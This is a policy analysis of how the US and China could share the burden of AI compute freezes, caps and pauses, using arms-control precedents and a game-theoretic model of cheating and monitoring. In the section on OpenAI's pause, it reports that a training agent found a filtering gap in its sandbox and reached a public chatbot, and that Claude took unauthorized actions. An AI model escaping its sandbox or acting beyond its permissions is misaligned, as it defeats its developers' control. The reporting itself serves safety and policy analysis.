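The agreement left out weapons in which the United States led. According to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the Americans had more long-range bombers and were fitting missiles with several independently aimed warheads each, which gave them more warheads. The Soviet Union was also deploying about 200 land-based missiles a year, while the United States had not increased its number since 1967, so a freeze stopped more Soviet construction than American.

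American supporters and critics of SALT I judged it against different baselines. Supporters compared the agreed levels with the forces they expected after five years without an agreement, according to an assessment in the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (2022). They deliberately ignored the levels at the start of the talks, when the Soviet Union had fewer missiles. Critics pointed to the terms, which allowed the Soviet Union more launchers and a much larger total payload.

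A freeze on compute would raise the same question. Say the leader expects to grow from 100 units to 250 within a year and the follower from 10 to 20. Neither side would give up anything it has today, but relative to the forecasts, the leader would give up 150 units and the follower 10. American negotiators would prefer to measure against the forecasts. Chinese negotiators could object that their own forecast is low because of American export controls, and that the United States should not get credit for forgoing chips its companies have only planned to buy. Even so, the freeze would help the follower by keeping the leader's advantage at 10:1 instead of letting it grow to 12.5:1.

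Pakistan has resisted a freeze on nuclear material because it believes the freeze would make India's lead permanent, and Beijing might object to an AI freeze for the same reason. For decades, diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva have discussed a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. The ban would apply identically to India and Pakistan, but Pakistan objects that India would keep its larger stocks. It also objects that a 2008 exemption from nuclear trade rules lets India import uranium for civilian reactors and save its own for weapons. The conference works by consensus, so Pakistan has been able to block negotiations since 2009. It wants any treaty to cover existing stocks too.

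The comparison is weaker in one respect, because plutonium lasts for thousands of years and AI chips become obsolete within several years. A freeze on chip stocks would therefore need a rule about replacements. The SALT I negotiators allowed each side to modernise its missiles but agreed not to enlarge silos by more than 10–15%, which limited the size of the missiles. If the United States and China could each swap old chips for the same number of new ones, their compute would keep growing under the freeze, so the replacements would have to match the old chips in processing power rather than number. The side that could buy the newest chips would still benefit, since it could do the same work with less electricity.

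### Equal cuts or equal totals

Congress approved the SALT I freeze but did not want its unequal limits to become a model. In the *Congressional Joint Resolution on the Interim Agreement* (1973), dated 30 September 1972, Congress included an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking the president to seek a later treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. The Nixon administration supported the amendment, according to *The Aftermath of SALT*.

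According to the Federation of American Scientists, equal numbers were one of the main American aims when the SALT II talks began that November. In 1974 President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed in Vladivostok that each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, including up to 1,320 with multiple warheads. They did not settle which weapons counted toward the total, and the two governments argued for years about how to treat cruise missiles and whether a Soviet bomber that the Americans called Backfire was a heavy bomber.

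American critics also warned that the two sides could have equal numbers of launchers but very unequal numbers of warheads. They calculated that the Soviet Union could stay within the Vladivostok total and still go from 1,410 warheads in its silos to 6,700 or more by 1985, by replacing old missiles with larger ones. The 1979 treaty partly addressed this by adding lower limits within the overall one. Its text, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, gives each side the same total of 2,400, falling to 2,250 from 1981. Within that total, each could have no more than 820 land-based launchers for missiles with multiple warheads.

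The Senate never voted on SALT II, because President Jimmy Carter asked it to wait after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Each government still said it would observe the treaty's terms as long as the other did. President Ronald Reagan abandoned this pledge in May 1986, after accusing the Soviet Union of violations.

SALT II could set equal totals because the two arsenals were already fairly close in size. The Soviet Union had about 1.4 missile launchers for each American one, and the United States had more bombers, so a common total of 2,400 did not require either side to transform its forces. At a compute ratio of ten to one, any common ceiling would require the leader to cut deeply, allow the follower to expand enormously, or do some of both.

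In 1973, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact opened talks in Vienna on troops in central Europe. The Warsaw Pact had more ground troops in the region and proposed similar cuts on both sides, which would have preserved its advantage. NATO proposed a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops for each alliance. The Warsaw Pact accepted the principle of a common ceiling in 1978, but by then the two sides disagreed about how many troops the Pact had. Its own figures were roughly 150,000 below Western estimates. The talks ended in 1989 without a treaty.

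A new negotiation produced the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in less than two years. The two alliances' members signed it in November 1990. It set identical ceilings for each group of states, including 20,000 tanks and 20,000 artillery pieces, so the Soviet Union and its allies had to destroy far more equipment than NATO did. They agreed after the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, decided that his country's advantage was no longer worth its cost. In December 1988 he had already announced that he would cut half a million troops without waiting for the West.

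China could cite the 1990 treaty as a precedent for a common ceiling on compute that would require the stronger side to make the larger cut. The precedent would have little influence in Washington at present. Gorbachev was giving up tanks that the Soviet economy could barely support, whereas American companies expect their chips to earn money and American officials want to stay ahead.

### The naval ratio and Japan's demand for equality

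When parties agree on a fixed ratio, they accept inequality openly and bargain over its size. At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a ten-year halt in building capital ships, the largest warships of the time, and a 5:5:3 ratio of capital-ship tonnage for the United States, Britain and Japan. The treaty limited the United States and the British Empire to 525,000 tons each and Japan to 315,000 (FCDO, 1924). Although these totals were unequal, the same limit of 35,000 tons per capital ship applied to every country.

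Japan's navy had calculated that it needed at least 70% of an opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific, where it would fight close to home. The American navy's assessment was similar, so the Americans wanted Japan at 60%, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. This broad agreement made the ratio harder to settle, because a fleet large enough to reassure Japan would also worry the United States. The difference between 60% and 70% was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the maximum size.

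Britain and Japan each accepted less than they could have claimed. Japan's delegates initially put the existing strengths of the British, American and Japanese fleets at 147:100:70.5, so Britain was agreeing to parity with the United States while its own navy was still stronger. The alternative was a building race in which Britain expected to finish third. Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, overruled his officers' protests. He wanted good relations with the United States and relief for the national budget, and in return for the lower ratio he obtained a ban on further fortification of certain Pacific islands.

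The Japanese officers who opposed the ratio gained influence after 1930. Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and *Time* reported that this would end the treaty on 31 December 1936. At a new conference in London, the Japanese delegation asked for a common upper limit. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), the head of the American delegation told the Senate that Japan wanted to replace 5-5-3 with 3-3-3 or 5-5-5. Under 3-3-3, the United States and Britain would scrap two fifths of their tonnage and Japan none, while 5-5-5 would let Japan build two thirds more.

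Japan's delegates hoped for a limit low enough to require substantial reductions from Japan too, and they offered small adjustments for countries with greater needs. The Americans still refused, and Japan left the conference in January 1936. Its spokesman blamed the other powers for refusing to concede equality and denied that Japan intended to build up to Britain's level, according to Papers Past's *JAPAN WITHDRAWS*. The United States, Britain and France signed a treaty that March, but Italy did not. The treaty placed no limit on total tonnage. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice as heavy as the old treaty had allowed.

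The ratio held for more than a decade, which is a long time in AI. But many Japanese officers saw the lower number as a judgement on their country's rank, and the compensation Kato had won did not satisfy them. A ratio for compute would carry the same risk. At 5:3, with the leader at 50 units, the follower could triple its present stock, but China would still have to sign an agreement that ranked it second. At 10:1, it would have to accept the lower rank without gaining any room to grow.

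American governments have chosen their standard according to whether they were ahead or behind. They rejected a common limit in 1936, when the American navy was larger than Japan's, and sought one in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union had more missiles and more troops in Europe. Japanese negotiators wanted a common limit and Soviet negotiators resisted one, also according to their position. Neither Washington nor Beijing could therefore expect the other to treat its preferred standard as a neutral principle, especially since the country that is behind may one day be ahead.

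### Equal security with unequal forces

The American case against naval parity with Japan in 1936 is still the best-developed argument for unequal limits. Davis made it in a statement he telegraphed to Washington, *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. "Equal armaments do not insure equal security," he wrote. He argued that a country was secure if it could defend its own waters, which depended on distance, coastlines, fortifications, land and air forces, and how far it had to send its ships. Japan needed a smaller fleet because any attacker would have to cross an ocean. A Japanese fleet equal to the American one would be superior wherever the two were likely to fight. Davis instead offered proportional cuts, which would have preserved the ratio.

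His argument depended on geography, which does not limit AI in the same way. Two navies can each be stronger near home, so unequal fleets could leave both countries safe. But a model that finds weaknesses in computer networks is as effective across the Pacific as it is at home. For AI, the closest equivalent to distance is the time a country has to detect a secret advance and respond before that advance becomes decisive.

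In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates how this time would change if the follower had more compute. In his main scenario, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If it had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would need 4.4 months. Gan estimates that deterring it from a secret advance would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These results come from a model with invented starting values and are not forecasts for China, but they support an American objection to common ceilings, which is that each step toward equal compute would shorten the warning the United States receives.

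China would have an equally serious objection. Gan derives the follower's catch-up time from the model, but assumes how long the follower would have to answer a secret advance by the leader. A leader that resumed training in secret would begin with better models and ten times the compute. For Beijing, equal security might therefore require the leader to accept more inspections or keep more of its chips switched off. Davis could point to a map to explain why Japan needed fewer ships, but American and Chinese negotiators would have to agree on a model of AI progress before they could say how much compute each country needed to be equally safe. Each side would favour assumptions that allowed it more compute.

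Equal security also gives the stronger side a permanent argument for staying stronger. Davis said that the existing ratios had already provided equal security "as nearly as is humanly possible", and American officials could say the same about today's distribution of chips. Equal security therefore works better as a check on terms reached by another standard than as a formula for setting them.

### Equal cost and the climate precedent

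Climate negotiators have faced a similar problem with countries that differ in wealth, growth and energy supply. The American economists Joseph Aldy and William Pizer have compared ways to judge whether national pledges to cut emissions involve comparable effort. They wanted measures that captured the whole effort, that outsiders could calculate from available data, and that applied to every country. Their candidates included a country's emissions compared with a past year or with a forecast, the price it puts on carbon, and the economic cost of its cuts.

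Aldy and Pizer found no single measure of climate effort that met all their requirements. Comparing emissions with a past year is easy, but a country whose industry has collapsed scores well without making any effort. Comparing emissions with a forecast corrects for this, but analysts must agree on what would have happened without the policy. Comparing carbon prices leaves out other policies, such as efficiency rules. Cost is closest to what people mean by effort, but it is the hardest to observe because economists have to estimate it with models. Aldy and Pizer therefore recommended using a set of measures and having independent experts analyse them. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries chose their own pledges and agreed to report on them, but did not adopt a common formula for effort.

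Whether AI restraint costs both countries equally depends on how the cost is measured. In the 100-and-10 example, each side gives up $20 billion a year, which is half of the follower's AI income but a fifth of the leader's. If each instead gives up 20% of its AI income, and every unit of a country's compute earns the same amount, the leader cuts 20 units and the follower 2, the same as the equal percentage cuts in the table. A negotiator who compared each loss with the size of the national economy, or with companies' expected future profits, would get a different answer each time.

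The companies that know the true costs have reasons to exaggerate them. American laboratories could present every delayed model as lost revenue, and Chinese developers could describe every lost chip as irreplaceable. Strategic losses are even harder to estimate, especially for officials who, like Bessent, want the American lead itself to last. Equal cost is probably most useful as a rough check on terms that look fair on paper, because it can reveal when one side is giving up something it did not need.

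### Why compute is harder to equalise than warships

Arms-control negotiators usually limited things that changed slowly. A battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, and a tank or missile launcher stayed in service for decades. By contrast, developers can finish a large data centre within months and rent chips in another country without moving them. Competition can also move to whatever a treaty leaves out. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers and other smaller warships, so the naval powers held another conference in 1930 to deal with them.

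Allies' chips would complicate the totals further. In 1972 the Soviet Union declared that it could build more submarines if America's NATO allies did, and the United States rejected the claim. China could similarly argue that chips in Britain or Japan strengthen the American side, particularly if they are in data centres run by American companies.

Another difficulty is that the same chips do both harmless and risky work. Davis told the London conference that he could not separate offensive warships from defensive ones, because any ship could serve either purpose. Gan's model divides a laboratory's compute among three uses: serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. A limit on total compute restricts all three. A leader with 100 units might need 70 to serve customers, while a follower with 10 might need 2. If each cut its total by 20% without reducing the compute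 for customers, the leader's research would fall from 30 units to 10 and the follower's from 8 to 6. The same percentage cut in hardware could therefore reduce research by very different percentages.

In Gan's main scenario, research speed rises only with the square root of research compute, so a developer needs four times as much to advance twice as fast. If both sides keep the same share of their compute for research, the speed that each gets from its own research changes as follows.

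| Change in compute | Leader's research speed | Follower's research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units less for each | 3% lower | 29% lower |
| 20% less for each | 11% lower | 11% lower |
| Common ceiling of 50, which both reach | 29% lower | 124% higher |

These figures hold the quality of each side's models constant and leave out what the follower learns from the leader. They still give a good reason to prefer equal percentage cuts, which slow both sides' research by equal percentages as long as extra compute helps both to the same degree, even if the true relationship is not a square root. But American chips may do more for research than the same number of chips in China, because better models can help develop their successors. In Gan's scenario, research on the same compute becomes ten times as fast between when AI automates machine-learning engineering and when it surpasses human scientists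 in every field.

Better algorithms would also change how much each side can do with the compute it is allowed. Finke points out that a limit on training compute would not stop progress, because developers would continue to improve their methods and data. Suppose both sides accept a 20% cut, to 80 and 8 units, and a new method then doubles what developers can do with each unit. If both sides learn it, they have the equivalent of 160 and 16 units. The ratio is still 10:1, but both countries can do more than they could before the cut. If only the leader learns the method, the effective ratio becomes 20:1, even though neither side has more compute than agreed. If only the follower learns it, the ratio falls to 5:1.

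The naval and missile negotiators faced a milder form of this problem and responded by limiting quality, as with the 35,000-ton limit on ships and the rule on silo dimensions. Those limits could be checked because an inspector could measure a hull and a satellite could photograph a silo. An algorithm is harder to check because it may be a few pages of code that a company has good commercial reasons to keep secret. Negotiators could require companies to disclose their methods, but the leader would then give the follower part of the advantage that the standard was supposed to preserve.

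For a first pledge on compute, equal percentage cuts look the most workable. They would not require China to accept a wider gap or the United States to surrender its lead at once, and the two governments could apply them without first agreeing on a theory of security or the value of a chip. China's strongest objection would be the same as Pakistan's, that proportional terms make an unequal starting point permanent. The SALT I negotiators answered a similar objection from the American side by limiting their freeze to five years and promising further talks. Because the world's compute is doubling about every seven months, an AI pledge would need a much shorter term, perhaps a year, and China would probably want a commitment from the start to narrow the gap in the next agreement.

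## What the same pause costs each side

Under a percentage cut in compute, developers in both countries would keep training models, but on less hardware. A pause would stop them from training stronger models, and it could take three forms. In a standstill, American and Chinese developers stop at the level of their own best models. In a catch-up pause, American developers stop first, and Chinese developers may continue until they reach the American level. In a one-sided pause, American developers stop and Chinese developers continue.

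Suppose the best American model scores 150 on some scale of capability, the best Chinese model scores 140, and American developers stop for two years. After a standstill the scores are still 150 and 140. After a catch-up pause both are probably 150. After a one-sided pause the American score is 150 and the Chinese score is probably higher.

| Pause | Cost to the United States | Cost to China |
|---|---|---|
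| Standstill | Two years of better models, and the most unused training capacity | Two years of better models, while its companies sell weaker ones than their rivals |
| Catch-up pause | The same, plus the lead | Little until its models reach the American level |
| One-sided pause | The same, plus the risk of falling behind | Fewer new American models to learn from |

China has reason to refuse a standstill, because its companies would be stuck competing against stronger American models for as long as the pause lasted, with no way to catch up. They would also have to stop distilling American models, since learning from a better model raises capability just as original research does. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for parity, or at least the right to build up to it, as Japan did with warships.

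A catch-up pause would answer that objection, but the United States would lose its lead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* treats a longer lead over China as a way to get more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. Anthropic has argued that the political systems in which developers build the most advanced AI will shape the technology's rules and norms. Anyone who accepts either argument would consider losing the lead worse than the delay.

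If the United States paused alone, China would slow down too. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed AI scenarios, puts the American lead at four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The group therefore thinks restraint by the United States alone could provide a year or so of extra time at most, while an international agreement could provide years and perhaps decades.

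### Revenue, idle chips and OpenAI's pause

A company that stops training can still sell access to its existing models. AI Futures Project suggests enforcing a short pause by requiring companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and to leave the rest idle. This might raise revenue in the short term. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of compute. Chips that OpenAI took out of training that week could have served some of the customers it turned away.

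Demand would limit how long this could last. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and users in 2025, so moving all of it to users would about double the capacity it has to sell. It would have to sell the extra capacity without a better model to offer, probably at lower prices. Investors would also find it hard to justify OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations if the companies' models stopped improving for a year or two. Fortune (2026) reported in September that both were preparing to list their shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars.

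Chinese developers have far less revenue to lose, but a standstill would hurt their prospects more. A company with the second-best model can usually hope that its next release will be the best, and a standstill would take that hope away.

The investment figures are even more unequal. Suppose investors expected a 10% annual return on the private money they put into AI in 2025, and a pause delayed that return by a year. On Stanford's figures, the delay would cost American investors $28.6 billion and Chinese investors $1.2 billion. Both amounts exceed the real loss, because the chips would keep earning money from users. Still, American negotiators could say their side was giving up 23 times as much, while Chinese negotiators could say each side was giving up the same 10%.

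Long contracts make stopping more expensive, because a developer that has ordered data centres several years ahead must pay for them whether or not it is allowed to train. A chip with a useful life of five years also loses a fifth of that life if it stands idle for a year. Chinese developers that rent their chips could let some contracts lapse to save money, but under the American rule of November 2026 the provider might need a licence before it could rent them the same capacity again.

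OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October 2026 gives some idea of what a developer has to stop. The company was training an agent to search an offline copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system for other gaps.

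The Beijing news site Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid API kept working throughout the pause. It also reported that OpenAI would not restart the interrupted run and would begin a new one with additional safeguards. OpenAI therefore lost some of the compute it had already used, as well as the 11 days.

An earlier pause permanently increased the compute OpenAI needs for some of its work. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest run on hold. When it resumed, it added a monitoring system that increases the compute needed for the work it covers by about 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the same chips can do about a sixth less of that work. The system must alert staff within 30 minutes, and if they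 cannot rule out a real problem in another 30, they must halt the run (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic did not match the August pause at first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported its position that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require a pause. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused part of its own work. Qianlong added that about 150 of Anthropic's product engineers moved to safety and reliability teams, a loss to product work that a count of chips would not include.

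Sam Altman acknowledged in September that a shift towards safety would have drawbacks and said they would be worth accepting, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). OpenAI later said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But any ground it lost was mostly to other American companies, which kept training, so the American lead over China hardly changed. The pause lasted 11 days, which is too short for a company to cancel chip orders or lose researchers, but a year-long national pause would lead to both.

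### Why a six-month lag can take twelve months to close

How much lead the leader loses by pausing depends on how quickly the follower catches up. Gan divides the follower's progress into its own research and what it learns from the leader (diffusion). In the simplest version of his model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it slows as the follower has less left to copy.

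Let g be the gap when the leader stops, a the follower's own progress per month, and d the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. At any moment the gap is shrinking by a plus d times the gap. Solving this equation gives the gap after t months:

gap = (g + a/d) × e^(−dt) − a/d

The follower has caught up when the gap is zero. If u stands for dg/a, the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops, this happens when e^(−dt) equals 1/(1 + u). Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

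T = (1/d) × ln(1 + u)

An example with a gap of 100 points shows why T is longer than the lag. Suppose the follower has kept pace with the leader, six months behind. It must then be advancing by 100/6, or 16.7, points a month. If diffusion supplies 13.3 of these points and its own research supplies 3.4, then d is 0.133 and u is 3.9.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
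|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

After six months the follower still has 31 points to go, though it would have closed the gap by then if it had kept its first month's speed. It covers the last of those points almost entirely through its own research. Without any diffusion, the catch-up time would equal the lag.

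Gan took the six-month lag and this example's 12-month catch-up time from AI Futures Project as inputs, then calculated how much diffusion would make both true. The result is about 80% of the follower's initial progress, or 81% in his full model, where research also speeds up over time. Nobody has measured this share. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, a four-month lag would raise the share to 94% and an eight-month lag would lower it to 58%. With the seven-month lag that researchers estimated earlier this year, it would be about 70%.

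If diffusion is that important, American companies could gain time by protecting their work better. In the full model, the catch-up time rises from 12 months to 14.9 if diffusion is halved, and from 12 to 13.5 if the follower's own research speed is cut by a quarter, as tighter chip controls might do.

A leader could also slow down without stopping. It keeps its lead permanently if it advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research, because the follower stops gaining from diffusion once the two are level. In the model, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed. Speed rises with the square root of compute, so the leader can match that with 0.13 squared, or about 1.7%, of its usual research compute. It normally spends half its compute on research, so the minimum is about 0.86% of its total compute. If it uses only 0.5%, the follower overtakes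 it after about 20 months.

A leader that keeps to the minimum ends up with almost no lead and no time to react. The timing of a slowdown also matters. Gan tested a domestic rule that slows American development whenever the monthly risk of catastrophe reaches a ceiling. The rule made American models safer but raised the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. It slowed the leader most near the end, and the follower then reached the same dangerous level with weaker safeguards. A rule that held capability research to 5% of compute throughout and gave 25% to safety research lowered the probability to 41%.

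### Why the time to respond shrinks during a pause

If both sides observe a standstill, the gap between their models stays the same, but both keep installing chips. A government that cheated in the second year would therefore start with much more compute than one that cheated on the first day.

Compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, close to the seven months Epoch AI has measured worldwide. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research would begin twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. Diffusion would begin at its old speed because the gap has not changed. In the 100-point example, own research would start at 6.8 points a month after one year and 13.6 after two, and the formula would give catch-up times of 8.2 and 5.1 months. The full model, which also includes compute growth during the secret programme, gives slightly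 longer times.

| Months of kept pause | Catch-up time after a secret advance (months) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

These are also the times the leader has to respond if it can resume training immediately. If it first needs two months to reassemble its teams and free its chips from other work, it has two months less in each case.

A fixed deadline for inspectors would therefore eventually fail. Suppose the pledge requires them to find any secret programme within 10 months. That is soon enough at the start, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up. If the follower starts cheating a year later, it catches up in 8.61 months, so inspectors could meet their deadline and still find it ahead. The pledge could shorten the deadline each year, or end before the catch-up time fell below 10 months.

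### When cheating pays

A long response window helps little if a government expects to gain by cheating even if it might be caught. Gan models this as a game in which each country either pauses or advances. He gives survival a value of 1 and strategic control a value of 4, which the two countries split equally if neither gets ahead. The probability of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

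When both pause, each country has a 90% chance of keeping a value of 3, minus a cost of 0.2, for an expected value of 2.5. A country that advances alone and stays undetected has an 80% chance of keeping 5, minus a cost of 0.8, for an expected value of 3.2. The same arithmetic gives the other two results.

| A country's own choice | The other pauses | The other advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
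| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and get a payoff of 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 from pausing together.

Monitoring makes a secret advance a gamble. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if inspectors miss it, but only 1.0 if they catch it in time, because the other country then restarts and both are in an open race. The gamble is worth no more than honest cooperation once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32%. With a 12-month window, a very modest system that takes 31 months on average to find a secret programme is enough. With a six-month window, inspectors need a system twice as fast, which costs twice as much.

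Each government will pay for monitoring only while cooperation is worth more than racing, even after that expense. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, this holds as long as the response window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would rather race than pay for them. The 18.9-month estimate changes considerably with the inputs.

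| Change to the scenario | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both sides do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes keeping the pledge safer without making a secret advance more rewarding. In a simulation, a three-year pause reduced the probability of catastrophe by about a third. Applying the same reduction to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Cooperation is then worth 2.6, so cheating is less tempting, both countries will accept a greater burden from inspections, and a window of 5.44 months is enough.

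When monitoring costs half as much, the length of the pause sets the limit of 31.8 months. In the game, the pause lasts 36 months, and a secret advance begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the leader is due to restart.

Deterrence in this sense leaves a lot of risk. If the chance of being caught in time is 32%, a government that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success. Even if both countries paid the most they would accept at the start, the cheat would still succeed 51% of the time. An American president might well refuse to rely on those odds, whatever the average payoff. Monitoring also does not guarantee cooperation, because each country will still race if it expects the other to.

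Long pauses are also hard to sustain in the game. In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the two governments delay superintelligence to 2040, with a five-year pause at the end. With the game's basic inputs, cooperation would fail before the end of the second year. A five-year pause would need much cheaper inspections, slower growth in compute, or both.

### What happens when the two sides are closer

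The catch-up pause that China would probably prefer is the hardest to police. With the leader's compute, a follower six months behind would need only 4.4 months to catch up. Neither country would agree to start such a pause at the assumed cost of monitoring, though they might if monitoring cost half as much.

If the follower's models already match the leader's, any secret progress puts the follower ahead immediately. The leader then has time to respond only if a small advantage does no harm. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would decide the contest. If a lead worth six months of full-speed progress is enough, two equal countries never cooperate. They cooperate until month 12.4 if it takes 12 months' worth, and until month 22.8 if it takes 18.

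A standstill has the opposite weakness, in that the weaker country gets less from it. In the game, each country gets half of the control when both pause or both race, but China might reasonably expect less than half if its models stay behind. When the follower's share falls to 45%, cooperation is worth less to it, while a successful secret advance is worth as much as before. The last month of cooperation then moves from 18.9 to 10.8, or to 2.9 with a 40% share. China's objection to having weaker models is therefore a problem for the United States too, because a partner that gains little from a pledge has more reason to break it.

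Negotiators could look for terms between the two. Leaving diffusion aside, Gan finds that a pledge is worth starting only if a follower with as much compute as the leader is at least 11.6 months behind. The minimum lag falls to 7.3 months if the follower has half the leader's compute, and to 4.9 months if it has a quarter. For a ratio of seven to one, the same formula gives about 3.5 months. So China might be allowed to close about half of a seven-month lag before stopping, provided it did not also catch up in chips. Diffusion would shorten the response window and lengthen the safe lag, unless American companies protected their models and methods much better than they do now.

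### How far to trust the dates

All these dates depend on an assumed scenario that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates for a similar milestone between 2027 and 2030. In the scenario, full-speed development would then take 18 months to produce AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Doubling the 18 months only moves the last month of cooperation from 18.9 to 19.1, but other assumptions matter much more.

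China's own research may be stronger than the main scenario assumes. The scenario sets the follower's research speed at 13% of the leader's, which by the square-root rule corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's compute. China has about a seventh of the American total, which would give it a speed of 38%. Gan's closest alternative scenarios use speeds of 27% and 42%, and cooperation then ends in month 8.0 and month 2.5 respectively. Poor software for Chinese chips would lower China's actual speed, so the main scenario's estimate of month 18.9 may not be far off, but it looks optimistic.

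The assumption that the follower secretly runs its whole normal programme errs in the other direction, because a programme of that size seems hard to hide. If the follower could conceal only a tenth of its compute, its own research in the 100-point example would begin at 1.1 points a month. Catching up would take almost 20 months at the start of the pause and nearly 11 after two years, and the response window would stay above 6.89 months for the whole 36-month pause. The size of the largest programme a country could hide therefore matters at least as much as its total stock of chips.

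The game's probabilities of catastrophe, 40% for a race and 10% for a mutual pause, are also less extreme than those in the rest of the model, which are 80% for a race and 2.3% for a completed three-year pause. With the rest of the model's probabilities, the leader would at first do better to let the other country cheat and win than to restart a race that would probably destroy both. Its threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less deadly, and cooperation lasts only until month 10.4. The 2.3% risk holds only if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If both have to complete their development safely, a two-year mutual pause leaves a 79% risk of catastrophe instead of 7%.

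The most doubtful assumption is that a temporary lead is decisive. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader pauses for the full 36 months without noticing, the follower passes the leader's frozen models after a year. But it then has nobody to learn from, and according to the model's equations, it is only about a fifth of the way to AI that surpasses human scientists by month 36. That is about ten months of progress at the leader's normal speed. When the leader restarts, it still finishes first, in month 39.6.

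Cheating would fail in this case if only finishing first mattered. It would succeed only if the follower could use better models to do something decisive during those two years, such as disabling the other country's computer networks or stealing enough of its research to keep it behind. A cyberattack on that scale is plausible with models that can already break into well-defended networks, although the victim would have strong reason to end the pause immediately. If a temporary lead is worth less than Gan assumes, a pledge could work with slower inspections and last longer.

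The leader's quick recovery is also dangerous because it leaves less time to test each new model carefully. At the start of the pause, the leader needed 18 months to reach the final level. After 36 months of adding chips, it needs 3.6 months, about a fifth as long. AI Futures Project warns that compute left over from an international pause could make development very fast once the agreement ended. Its Plan A has each side threaten to destroy the other's compute to discourage either from leaving.

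## Setting a limit on computing power

A cap on computing power can limit the growth in chips that makes a long pause hard to police, and it burdens developers less than a complete stop. But negotiators would first have to agree on what to measure, and each measure would restrain the two countries differently.

| What the cap limits | Which side it binds first | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|
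| Size of each training run | The United States, which has larger clusters | Split the training into stages, distil a stronger model or find better methods |
| Chips owned | The United States, if both have the same ceiling | Rent or hide chips, or move them from other work to training |
| Share of compute spent on research | Probably China, whose developers serve fewer customers on their own chips | Label research as customer service or buy more chips |
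| Capability of the finished model | The United States, if the ceiling is near its present level | Submit a weaker version for testing |

### Training runs and chip stocks

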